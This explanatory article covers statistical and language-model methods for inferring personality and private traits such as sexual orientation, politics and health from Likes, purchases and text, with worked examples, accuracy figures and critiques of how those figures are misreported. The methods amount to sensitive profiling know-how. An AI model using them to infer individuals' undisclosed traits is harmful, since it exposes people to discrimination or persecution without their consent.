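# Inferring personality and private traits from digital footprints

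## Digital footprints, traits and the method of inference

Personality inference from digital footprints is the use of statistical models to estimate people's traits from the records they leave when they use digital services and devices. These records, called *digital footprints*, include Likes, posts, photographs, search queries, purchases and phone sensor readings. Researchers have used them to try to estimate personality, political views, sexual orientation, intelligence and mood. Before social media, psychologists had already tried to infer personality from written text and from the look of people's offices and bedrooms. Digital services allow such inference on a larger scale. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, pointed out that a company or government can make these estimates for large numbers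 of people without asking them and without their noticing.

Much of the worry about inferring traits from digital footprints depends on distinguishing what people disclose, what services record and what others work out from the record. The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) calls these volunteered, observed and inferred data. Volunteered data, such as a social network profile, are what people create and share on purpose. Observed data come from recording what people do, as when a phone logs its location. Inferred data, such as a credit score, come from analysis. A Like belongs to more than one of these categories. Someone who clicks Like on a band's page volunteers the fact that they like the band. An analyst who concludes from this and a hundred other clicks that the person is probably young and liberal has produced inferred data that the person never supplied.

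The Article 29 Working Party, then the European Union's advisory body on data protection, classed such conclusions as "new" personal data for this reason in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to the guidelines, profiling often infers something about an individual from "the qualities of others who appear statistically similar". Even if you decline to state your politics, they can be inferred from thousands of strangers who share your tastes and did state theirs. Kosinski and colleagues give the example of a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant, and sent them matching offers. The retailer could make this prediction even if a customer had told it nothing, and the prediction could also be wrong.

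### Attributes, traits and states

An *attribute* is any characteristic that a model might estimate, including age, religion, smoking, or whether a person's parents separated. A *trait* is a lasting disposition that varies between people, such as extraversion. A *state* is a condition that changes within one person over hours, days, or weeks, such as mood or stress.

Traits and states can have the same content, as when one person is talkative by disposition and another is talkative only tonight. Whole trait theory, a prominent account in personality psychology, treats a trait as the distribution of a person's states, with an average and a spread. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* illustrates this with the extravert, who is not outgoing in every situation but acts that way more often than an introvert does when the occasion arises. The boundary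 is loose in practice, since researchers have used "state" for anything from the present moment to the past week, according to *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*. The distinction between traits and states matters for inference because a footprint built up over years should be better evidence of someone's average than of how they feel today.

Most of the research estimates the *Big Five* traits. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, recount where these came from. Human languages have thousands of words for personality, but people's ratings on those words go together: anxious people also tend to be fearful, and organised people tend to be hardworking. In the mid-twentieth century psychologists used these patterns to condense the vocabulary into a few broad dimensions:

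- Openness to experience covers intellectual curiosity, imagination and sensitivity to art.
- Conscientiousness covers organisation, productivity and responsibility.
- Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and a tendency to positive emotion.
- Agreeableness covers compassion, respectfulness and trust.
- Neuroticism covers anxiety, depression and emotional volatility. Some studies turn the scale round and report "emotional stability" instead.

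Each Big Five trait is a continuum, so people are extraverted to different degrees. Each trait also includes narrower habits, such as leaving one's room messy. Schwaba and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is only a useful description. Studies in other languages and cultures often find different structures, humour falls outside the five traits, and anger combines low agreeableness with high neuroticism. Even perfect estimates of the Big Five would therefore leave out much about a person.

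### How a questionnaire yields a score

Researchers usually measure these traits by *self-report*, meaning a person's own answers to a questionnaire. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of items for such questionnaires, and its sample questionnaire has fifty statements, ten for each trait. Respondents describe themselves as they generally are now, compared with others they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. They rate each statement from "very inaccurate" (1 point) to "very accurate" (5 points).

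Half the extraversion statements describe an extravert ("Am the life of the party", "Start conversations") and half describe the opposite ("Don't talk a lot", "Keep in the background"). The second half is scored in reverse, so an answer of 2 counts as 4. Suppose a woman answers 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 to the first half, which total 20. She answers 2, 2, 1, 4 and 3 to the second half, which become 4, 4, 5, 2 and 3 and total 18. Her extraversion score is 38, on a scale from 10 to 50, which is hard to interpret without knowing what other people score.

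### The trained method, step by step

Most studies of social media share one design, which Settanni, Azucar and Marengo describe in *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media*. Volunteers fill in a questionnaire and give the researchers access to their accounts. Software turns the account data into *features*, such as the number of friends, the frequency of certain words in posts, or which pages the person has liked. The researchers then test how well the features predict the questionnaire scores. They generally choose features by how strongly they are associated with the scores, without needing a theory of why, so a liked page can help predict a score even if nobody can explain the connection.

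Likes can be arranged in a table with one row per user and one column per page, with a 1 where the user liked the page and a 0 elsewhere. Kosinski and colleagues had 58,466 users, 55,814 Likes and about 10 million user–Like pairs, so about 99.7% of the cells were 0. Predicting openness directly from all the columns would mean estimating 55,814 weights. A formula with as many weights as people with known scores can generally reproduce any set of scores, even meaningless ones.

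The usual remedy is to compress the table first by *singular value decomposition*, which writes the table *M* as a product of three matrices, *M = UΣVᵀ*. *U* describes the users, *V* describes the pages, and Σ holds the singular values. Each *component* is a weighted sum of the table's columns, with the weights chosen so that a few components can rebuild the table as closely as possible. The singular values measure how much each component contributes to the table, so analysts keep the components with the largest values and drop the rest.

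A toy case with three users and four pages is small enough to do by hand:

| User | Poetry | Museum | Racing | Motorcycles | "Activity" | "Taste" | Openness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 42 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 38 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 30 |

The decomposition yields two components, with singular values of about 2.45 and 1.41. "Activity" gives each page a weight of ½, so a user's score on it is half their number of Likes. "Taste" gives ½ to poetry and the museum and −½ to racing and motorcycles. The names are only for convenience, as the calculation produces numbers without labels. The weights group poetry with the museum because the same people liked both; nobody coded them as similar. Here the two components rebuild every row exactly. Chloe's, for example, is 1 × (½, ½, ½, ½) plus −1 × (½, ½, −½, −½), which is (0, 0,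 1, 1). With real data, the compression loses some detail. Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 components, or 30 for some attributes that few users had reported.

Next comes *regression*, which finds the weights that best turn components into questionnaire scores. The formula is

openness = α + β₁ × activity + β₂ × taste

and for these three people the solution is 34 + 2 × activity + 6 × taste. This gives 42 for Ana, 38 for Ben and 30 for Chloe, as it should. Now take Dan, who has never filled in a questionnaire and has liked only the poetry page. His activity is ½ and his taste is ½, so the formula puts his openness at 34 + 1 + 3 = 38. That is the inference. For attributes with two values, such as smoker or non-smoker, analysts use logistic regression, which converts the same kind of weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

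The perfect fit for Ana, Ben and Chloe is not evidence that the formula can predict openness, because three adjustable numbers (α, β₁ and β₂) would fit three people's scores perfectly even if the scores were random. *Cross-validation* tests the formula on people who were not used to fit it. The analyst splits the users into groups, commonly ten, fits the regression on all but one, predicts the scores in the remaining group, and repeats this until each group has been left out once.

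In the toy case each "group" is one person. Data from two people cannot determine three numbers, so only "taste" can stay in the formula. Fitting it to Ana and Ben gives 38 + 4 × taste, which predicts 34 for Chloe, 4 points too high. Fitting it to Ben and Chloe gives 38 + 8 × taste, which predicts 46 for Ana, also 4 points too high. Fitting it to Ana and Chloe predicts 36 for Ben, 2 points too low. The average error is now more than 3 points instead of zero, and this is a more realistic estimate of how well the formula predicts scores for new people. But the people left out come from the same pool of volunteers as the rest, so cross-validation does not show how well the formula would work in another country or ten years later.

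### Zero-shot inference by a language model

A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to predict and produce text, makes inference possible without the volunteers. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes zero-shot prompting as giving a model only instructions, without example inputs and outputs. In *zero-shot inference* of personality, the user pastes in something a person wrote or said and requests a rating. The prompts can be very plain. Those in *LEX-EC* (2026) begin by telling the model that it is an expert in inferring Big Five traits from text, then request "low" or "high" for each trait in a fixed format. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used finer scales. In one set-up the model scored each trait from 1 to 5, and in another it filled in a ten-item questionnaire based on the participant's narrative. In a variant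 called chain-of-thought prompting, the model lists the relevant cues in the language and considers what they imply before it gives a score. If the prompt includes a few solved examples, the method is called "few-shot".

The two approaches get the link between evidence and trait from different sources. In the toy regression, the weight on poetry rests entirely on Ana and Ben liking the poetry page and scoring higher than Chloe. A language model's ratings draw on whatever its general training text contained about how people talk and what they are like. This is useful where questionnaire scores are scarce, which is one reason *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) gives for studying zero-shot use. The paper treats the zero-shot result as a lower bound on what the models can do before further training.

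However, a language model's "high" has no fixed cut-off, whereas a regression fitted to questionnaire scores gives its answers in questionnaire points. Two sensible wordings of the same request may also produce different ratings. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to the prompt among the main unresolved problems. A regression's weights can also be inspected. *LEX-EC* had the model support its ratings with a quotation and an explanation, but the explanation is itself generated text and may not match how the model reached the rating.

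Some studies use both approaches. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) gave a model interview transcripts with a zero-shot prompt, and also converted the transcripts into embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. It then trained a ridge regression, which keeps its weights small to limit overfitting, to predict trait scores from the embeddings, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The embeddings play the same role as the compressed components in predictions from Likes.

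### What "accurate" refers to

Zero-shot inference can estimate traits without questionnaire scores, but checking the estimates still requires an outside measure, which for personality is nearly always self-report. Kosinski and colleagues describe psychological traits as *latent*, meaning that they can't be measured directly, only approximated, for example through answers to questions. The reported accuracy of a personality model is therefore mostly its agreement with how people describe themselves.

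Suppose Dan later fills in the questionnaire and scores 31, where the formula predicted 38. A study would record an error of 7 points. One Like for a poetry page may have been poor evidence, or Dan may underrate himself, and the comparison doesn't show which. Self-report is still a reasonable yardstick. Schwaba and colleagues note that other methods, such as ratings by friends and family, tend to give similar results.

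The same holds for many attributes that sound more factual. Kosinski and colleagues took political views from users' Facebook profiles, and sexual orientation from the profiles' "interested in" field. A gay man who listed only women there would count as heterosexual in the data, so a model that classified him as gay would be marked wrong.

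## What correlations and AUC figures say about one person

Kosinski and colleagues recruited volunteers for their study of Likes through myPersonality, a Facebook application that collected Likes, profile details and psychological test results from American users who agreed to share them. The researchers used cross-validation to measure how well Likes predicted each attribute.

For attributes with two values, they reported the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.95 for African Americans versus Caucasian Americans, 0.93 for women versus men, 0.88 for gay versus straight men, 0.85 for Democrats versus Republicans, 0.82 for Christians versus Muslims and 0.75 for lesbian versus straight women.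 The lowest figure was 0.60, for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

For attributes measured on a scale, they reported the correlation (*r*) between predicted and actual values, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. They suggested that answers about life satisfaction partly reflect passing moods, whereas Likes build up over a longer period. They also argued that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the personality test, a claim that depends heavily on how consistent the test was.

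Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked openly gay pages such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The predictions relied on popular pages that were only moderately indicative, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that avoiding explicitly gay content may not be enough to keep one's orientation private. Many straight men also like Britney Spears, so the model has to combine many weak cues, and some users provide very few. The median user had 68 Likes, and some had only one. In a test on 500 users with at least 300 Likes each, even one random Like gave predictions better than chance, and each further Like added less than the one before. A published AUC averages over all these people, so it overstates what the model can infer about someone with five Likes.

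### Why "88% of cases" misleads

Kosinski and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". A press release from the University of Cambridge changed this to "88% accurate for determining male sexuality", and Science News reported that the computer "correctly identified gay men 88 percent of the time". The abstract is defensible if a "case" means a pair of men, but the two later versions are wrong.

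An AUC of 0.88 means that, given one gay man and one straight man picked at random, the model's scores correctly identify which is which 88% of the time. The test requires knowing in advance that exactly one of the two men is gay, which nobody knows when searching a real population. In Scientific American's *The Media’s Coverage of AI is Bogus*, Eric Siegel, a former computer science professor, calls confusing this test with ordinary accuracy the "accuracy fallacy". He lists psychosis, criminality and suicide among the other things that researchers have supposedly predicted with high "accuracy".

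In a real search, the result also depends on the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the attribute. What matters to a man whom the model flags is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who really have the attribute. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the formula:

positive predictive value = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

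Here p is the base rate, α is the share of gay people the classifier correctly flags, and β is the share of straight people it correctly leaves unflagged. The numerator counts correct flags, and the denominator counts all flags. With a base rate of 4% and a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of each group, only 27% of flags are correct. Straight people greatly outnumber gay people, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90% of gay people.

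An AUC alone does not determine α and β, because they also depend on where the analyst sets the cut-off. For a given cut-off, they can be worked out if each group's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and the two curves are equally wide. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then √2 times the point on the standard normal curve that has a share equal to the AUC below it. For an AUC of 0.88, the distance is about 1.66 standard deviations. *CL*, a teaching note by Karl Wuensch of East Carolina University, explains this relation using men's and women's heights.

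In the sample, 4.3% of the men were gay. Out of 10,000 such men, 430 would be gay and 9,570 straight. To flag half of the gay men, the analyst sets the cut-off at their average score. About 4.8% of straight men also score above that point, which is 462 men, against 215 gay men. So 32% of the flags are correct. Lowering the cut-off finds more gay men at a steep price:

| Share of gay men flagged | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | Correct flags |
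|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 16 | 73% |
| 50% | 215 | 462 | 32% |
| 80% | 344 | 1,972 | 15% |

The first row is the least certain because it depends on the far tail of the curve, where real scores are most likely to depart from a normal distribution. Still, it suggests that such a model may be fairly reliable about a few men with extreme scores, while leaving nearly 400 of the 430 unidentified.

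The same calculation gives very different results for other attributes in the study, so how reliably a model can identify an individual's traits depends heavily on the attribute. Among women, 2.4% were lesbian and the AUC was 0.75. With a cut-off that flags half of the lesbian women, about 7% of all the women flagged would be lesbian. African Americans made up about 16% of the African American and Caucasian users combined, and the AUC was 0.95. With a cut-off that flags half of the African Americans, about 91% of the users flagged would be African American.

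Accuracy also varies with how well the researchers know the truth about each person. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) trained simple models on the purchases of 4,248 American customers, recording only whether each customer had ever bought from each of 1,619 product categories. The AUC was about 0.9 for gender and 0.73 for cigarettes, close to the figures from Likes, but only 0.61 for diabetes. About 12% of customers reported having diabetes. On the normal-curve assumption, a model that flagged half of those customers would be right in about 17% of its flags, not much better than the 12% expected from picking customers at random.

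However, the survey question was about anyone in the household or anyone sharing the account, so a customer counted as positive if a spouse had diabetes. When Berke and colleagues kept only people who lived alone and did not share their accounts, the AUC for diabetes rose to 0.82. At the same 12% base rate, about 41% of flags would then be correct. Some purchases are also much stronger evidence than a Like for Britney Spears. In their model, buying a container for used needles multiplied the odds of reported diabetes by more than seven. Berke and colleagues treat all their results as lower bounds, since Amazon has more customers, exact product titles and better models. That is plausible, but more data would not change the base rate.

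### What a correlation means for one person

For extraversion, r is 0.40, which can't be read directly as a percentage of people. Its square, 0.16, is the *variance explained*, meaning that the predictions account for 16% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the questionnaire scores. For one person, the size of the error is more useful. Suppose extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 7 points. Someone who guesses the average for everybody will typically be off by 7 points, while a model with r = 0.40 will typically be off by 7 × √(1 − 0.16), or about 6.4 points, so all the Likes together reduce the error by about 8%.

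Squaring the correlation makes the result look tiny, and some psychologists think this is unfair. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) call squaring "actively misleading" as a way to judge the size of an effect. They use a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates 0.45 with the total payoff and the dime's correlates 0.89, which fits a dime being worth twice as much as a nickel. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, as if the dime were worth four times as much. They prefer to compare a correlation with familiar ones, such as the 0.44 between height and weight among American adults. By that benchmark, Likes predict openness about as well as height predicts weight. The relation is real, but few people would rely on height to state a stranger's weight.

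Funder and Ozer also warn that correlations of 0.40 or more in psychology are likely to be gross overestimates, rarely found in large samples. The warning applies less here because the personality analysis included 54,373 people and used cross-validation, and the model combined 100 components instead of testing one cause. Later studies also found similar values. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Azucar and colleagues, which found average correlations between 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion.

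Another way to translate r is to ask how often the model correctly places someone above or below the median, the score that splits the population in half. If predicted and actual scores are jointly normal, the share is

0.5 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.40 this is 0.5 + 0.412/3.142, or about 63%. East Carolina University's note applies the formula to Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which also correlate 0.40: if Joe is taller than average, there is a 63% chance that his son is too. For openness the figure is 64%, for life satisfaction 55%, and for age 77%. A coin toss would get 50%.

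Readers may see a higher figure of 70% for the same correlation. It comes from the *binomial effect size display*, a popular method that adds half of r to 50%. Funder and Ozer point out that this method does not account for splitting continuous scores at the median. They note that adding a third of r comes much closer, which again gives about 63%.

Splitting people into two halves treats someone just above the median the same as an extreme extravert. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, splits both measures into thirds instead, so a random guess is right 33% of the time. With r = 0.25, a typical value for conscientiousness and job performance, a person in the top third of conscientiousness has a 44% chance of being in the top third of performance, a 33% chance of being in the middle third and a 24% chance of being in the bottom third. With r = 0.50, the chance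 of being in the top third rises to 55% and the chance of being in the bottom third falls to 14%. Correlations between footprints and personality mostly lie between these two values.

Mõttus concludes that "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" is true for at least half of the people it describes only when the correlation is above 0.40. Correlations are least informative about people in the middle. At r = 0.50, only 38% of those in the middle third on one measure are in the middle third on the other. So if a model with r = 0.40 puts you in the middle third for extraversion, you learn almost nothing about which third your questionnaire score would fall in.

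A stricter cut-off helps a little, as it did with sexual orientation. Mõttus considers an employer who wants the top quarter of performers but can test only conscientiousness, which correlates with performance at r = 0.25. If the employer selects the top half of scorers, 31% of those selected are top performers. Selecting only the top 5% raises this to 44% but misses 91% of the top performers.

### Baselines a figure must beat

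Nearly every published model beats random guessing. Predicting the most common answer for everyone is a harder baseline to beat. Of the users whose religion Kosinski and colleagues knew, 90% were Christian and 10% Muslim, so a program that predicts "Christian" for everyone, without using Likes, is 90% accurate. The table below compares this baseline with the accuracy that the published AUC would allow if scores again follow normal curves of equal width and the analyst chooses the cut-off that classifies the most people correctly.

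| Groups compared | AUC | Accuracy of the commonest answer | Best accuracy with Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American / Caucasian | 0.95 | 84% | 92% |
| Women / men | 0.93 | 62% | 86% |
| Gay / straight men | 0.88 | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Democrat / Republican | 0.85 | 65% | 79% |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.82 | 90% | 91% |
| Parents together / separated | 0.60 | 56% | 59% |

Likes add a lot to predictions of politics and gender. They add about three percentage points for parental separation, although the University of Cambridge described predictions of it as "accurate to 60%" and potentially worthwhile for advertisers. The model's predictions of men's sexual orientation are barely more accurate than labeling every man straight.

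That last comparison also shows the problem with plain accuracy, since a program can score well by calling every man straight and never find a gay man. AUC avoids this problem because it ignores how common each group is. According to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), its meaning as a probability stays the same however rare the group. Some researchers have advised against using AUC for rare events, but *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling it misleading, although it is incomplete. This seems right. The "88%" figure caused trouble because an AUC was described as if it were accuracy, and the remedy is to publish the base rate and the positive predictive value alongside the AUC.

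The third baseline is demographics alone. Sinan Aral, a social network researcher then at New York University, asked Science News whether knowing someone's age, state and gender would predict their politics just as well as Likes. Kosinski and colleagues had not run that comparison. His concern is reasonable because Likes predict age, gender and ethnicity better than they predict any personality trait. Fans of Hello Kitty, for example, tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness, but also younger than average, Democratic and African American. Part of the apparent link between a Like and a trait may therefore come from the Like's popularity with a particular age group.

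*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Facebook data improves income predictions based on demographics. Among 2,623 Americans with nationally representative incomes, Likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding the Facebook data to a range of socio-demographic variables raised the variance explained by 6 to 16 percentage points and the correlation to as much as 0.49. The Facebook data therefore contained useful information about income that the demographics did not, but far from enough to predict anyone's salary precisely.

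Whether demographics are a fair baseline depends on what one wants to know. A psychologist studying how personality appears in behaviour should subtract whatever age and gender explain. Someone worried about privacy has less reason to do so, since a company may hold a user's Likes without knowing their age or ethnicity, and a correct guess about their politics is just as intrusive even if it relies on age inferred from the Likes.

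### Measurement stripped of context

Gelman and colleagues argue that even a model that beat every baseline could mean less than its figures suggest. They were criticising studies in which people or algorithms judged sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They call treating a social matter like a litmus test the "fallacy of decontextualized measurement". They saw three mistakes: forcing a matter of degree into a yes-or-no answer, testing on groups that were half gay when about 4% of the population is, and removing the social setting in which people signal their orientation to some audiences and hide it from others.

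These criticisms apply unevenly to the study of Likes. Kosinski and colleagues did not use a sample that was half gay, and Likes are social acts, so the setting is not missing in the way it is from a cropped photograph. But they did reduce orientation to two labels, taken from a profile field. Gelman and colleagues note that identity, desire and behaviour do not always match, and that bisexuality may be the most common form of same-sex orientation among women. The third mistake is harder to assess. Men who list an interest in men on their profiles may also be more open in their Likes, while men who hide their orientation may avoid the pages that would reveal it. The 88% comes entirely from people who filled in the field, and it could be lower for the people with the most to lose from being identified.

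Gelman and colleagues propose adding a third answer, "unsure", for people near the cut-off. This would fit the arithmetic above, where the model is most reliable for the few men with extreme scores. They criticise the studies without dismissing them, arguing that partial classification is possible but that a high probability of being right in any particular case is hard to reach.

A model that classifies people imperfectly can still be good enough for its user. At the cut-off that finds half of the gay men, 32% of flagged men are gay, more than seven times the 4.3% rate among all men. That list would suit an advertiser selling holidays to gay couples, because showing an advert to the wrong man costs almost nothing. Siegel concedes that, in machine learning generally, ranking people better than chance improves many business and health care processes even if most individual predictions are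 uncertain. Funder and Ozer cite a study of more than 2,000 people in which extraversion correlated only 0.09 with holiday spending. That correlation is negligible for one shopper but matters to a department store with thousands of customers.

Errors matter much more when a flag can hurt someone. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, even if incorrect, could threaten a person's "well-being, freedom, or even life". In a culture where pregnancy outside marriage is unacceptable, for instance, vouchers from the retailer that predicted pregnancies could suggest to an unmarried woman's family, rightly or wrongly, that she is pregnant. A low positive predictive value doesn't protect her if her family believes she is pregnant. It also doesn't protect men from a government that persecutes gay men and doesn't mind mistakes. In a country with 10 million men and the base rate of the Facebook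 sample, the cut-off that finds 80% of gay men would flag 344,000 gay men and almost two million straight men.

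## How errors in personality questionnaires limit accuracy

Researchers test personality models against questionnaire scores, which contain errors of their own. People misread a statement, answer in a bad mood, or hesitate between two options and pick one almost at random. Their Likes can't predict these errors, so even an exact estimate of a person's openness would differ somewhat from their questionnaire score. Questionnaire errors therefore account for part of the gap between a correlation of 0.43 and a perfect 1.

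### Two estimates of reliability

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measure with itself. Psychologists usually treat a score X as a true score T plus a random error e. T is the average a person would get by answering the same questionnaire endlessly, without remembering earlier answers or changing. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

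With a reliability of 0.50, half the variance in scores reflects real differences between people and the other half is noise.

The most direct estimate of reliability is *test-retest reliability*, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the scores can agree only because of the true score T, so their correlation equals the reliability. People may remember their answers after two days, and their traits may have changed after two years, so *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) used an interval of about two weeks. Its 416 participants took the HEXACO-100, a 100-item questionnaire that measures honesty-humility and five traits much like the Big Five. The median retest correlation was 0.88 for these six broad traits, 0.81 for the narrower traits within them and 0.65 for single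 statements.

The other common estimate, *Cronbach's alpha*, needs only one sitting. It measures how strongly the answers to different statements go together. If a scale has k statements with equal variances and an average correlation of r̄ between them,

alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Alpha rises with the number of statements even when the average correlation between them, r̄, is low. The IPIP lists an alpha of 0.65 for a four-statement openness scale, which implies an r̄ of about 0.32. *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population* reports a higher alpha, 0.87, for openness on the NEO-PI-R, a Big Five inventory with 48 statements per trait, but this implies an r̄ of only about 0.12.

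Henry and colleagues trust retest correlations more than alpha. Their scale for unconventionality had an alpha of only 0.54 but a retest correlation of 0.78. Its statements cover different sides of the trait, so they correlate weakly with each other, yet people answered them much the same way two weeks later. Scales with higher retest correlations also tended to show better agreement between self-ratings and ratings by people who knew the person (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 25 scales). Alpha calculated from the same participants as the retests had no such link (−0.07), although alpha calculated from the students who had supplied the agreement figures did (0.52).

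Short scales are noisier because they average fewer answers, so errors cancel out less. If someone absent-mindedly marks 2 instead of 4 on a five-point statement, their average moves by half a point on a four-statement scale but by only a fifth of a point on a ten-statement scale. The HEXACO figures follow this pattern, with most of the gain coming early. They rise by 0.16 from single statements to the narrower traits, which have four statements each, and by 0.07 from those to the broad traits, which have sixteen.

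### Spearman's formula

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much noise in two measures lowers the correlation between them. Let X = T + e be one measure and Y = U + f the other, and assume that the errors e and f are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Random errors then add nothing to the covariance (the extent to which two measures vary together), so the covariance of X and Y equals that of T and U. They do add to the spread of each measure. By the definition of reliability, the standard deviation of X is the standard deviation of T divided by the square root of X's reliability, and the same holds for Y and U. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

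observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If two traits correlate 0.60 and the questionnaires for them have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.45. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that adding observations cannot reduce the gap between the observed and true correlations. The 2013 personality analysis included 54,373 people, which made its estimate of 0.43 precise but no closer to the true correlation.

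Dividing the observed correlation by the square root estimates the true correlation. Psychologists call this *disattenuation*.

### Are Likes as good as the openness test?

Kosinski and colleagues claimed that Likes are "roughly as informative" about openness as the personality test. They based this on their predictions' correlation of 0.43 with test scores, which is close to the test's retest correlation of 0.50.

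With a questionnaire retest correlation of 0.50, the highest correlation a model could reach with the questionnaire scores is about 0.71, so the 0.43 achieved using Likes is well short of the limit. A retest compares two noisy scores, but a perfect predictor has no noise. Spearman's formula, with reliabilities of 1 for the predictor and 0.50 for the questionnaire, gives a maximum of √0.50.

The same figure of 0.71 is also the correlation between the questionnaire and true openness. For Likes, the correlation with true openness is 0.43 / 0.71, or about 0.61. So the questionnaire accounts for 50% of the variance in true openness and Likes account for 37%. The claim survives in a weaker form, since Likes are somewhat less informative than the test but in the same range. (The ratio of 0.61 to 0.71 is the same as that of 0.43 to 0.50, so the original comparison was fair as a comparison between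 two predictors.)

For traits other than openness, Kosinski and colleagues found that predictions from Likes reached roughly half the questionnaire's retest correlation. Their prediction of extraversion reached r = 0.40, which implies a retest correlation of about 0.80. Likes predicted extraversion almost as well as openness, and openness stood out mainly because its questionnaire was a poor test that gave inconsistent results. After correction for questionnaire error, Likes correlate about 0.45 with true extraversion, compared with 0.89 for the questionnaire.

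If a questionnaire has a retest correlation of 0.50 and its scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, the same person's two scores will typically differ by 7 points. Dan, the user in the toy example who liked a poetry page, scored 31, while the formula predicted 38. With a questionnaire this noisy, his score could have differed by as much from his own earlier score.

### What a longer questionnaire changes

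The 2013 study measured all five traits with 20 statements, about four per trait. Its retest correlation of 0.50 for openness is low even for so short a form. The IPIP reports 0.66 over a year for another four-statement openness scale, which asks only about imagination and abstract ideas. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* cites retest correlations of 0.65 and 0.62 over six to eight weeks for the openness scales in two ten-item questionnaires. The closest match is 0.52, for a three-statement scale in *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood*. A long gap between the two tests would also lower a retest correlation, because some people would have changed. If the 2013 questionnaire's reliability was 0.66 instead of 0.50, the estimated correlation between Likes and true openness would drop from 0.61 to 0.53.

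*Measurement error in big five factors personality assessment* reports an average retest reliability of 0.71 for openness across 139 estimates. The table shows how the ceiling on accuracy rises with the reliability of the openness scale. The last column assumes that Likes correlate 0.61 with true openness.

| Openness scale | Statements | Reliability | Ceiling for a perfect predictor | Expected r for Likes |
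|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 study | about 4 | 0.50 (retest) | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Mini-IPIP6 | 4 | 0.66 (one-year retest) | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Average of published scales | varies | 0.71 (retest) | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| NEO-PI-R | 48 | 0.87 (alpha) | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| HEXACO-100 | 16 | 0.88 (13-day retest) | 0.94 | 0.57 |

If noisy questionnaires were the main obstacle, studies with better ones should report correlations well above 0.43. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers published from 2017 on. Only 44 reported keeping separate data for training, tuning and testing a model, a precaution against overstated results. From the 24 that allowed a comparison, the reviewers put the credible upper limits at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. This suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from the footprints or the models, though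 it is only a loose check on the table because the studies used many kinds of footprint.

Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, cite a higher average correlation, 0.56, for a later model trained on Likes. That figure comes from a comparison with human judges in which disattenuation (correction for measurement error) also matters. It is still lower than the usual correlation between two questionnaires. According to Novikov and colleagues, scores for the same trait on different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate between 0.6 and 0.9.

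### When the correction is fair

A psychologist who asks whether openness shows up in people's tastes is interested in openness itself, but a short quiz measures it with error. An observed correlation of 0.20 could therefore come from a weak link or from a strong one measured poorly. In a 1996 article summarised in Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Muchinsky treated telling these cases apart as the proper use of correcting correlations for measurement error. He also warned against comparing corrected correlations directly with uncorrected ones, and against treating the correction as a substitute for precise measurement.

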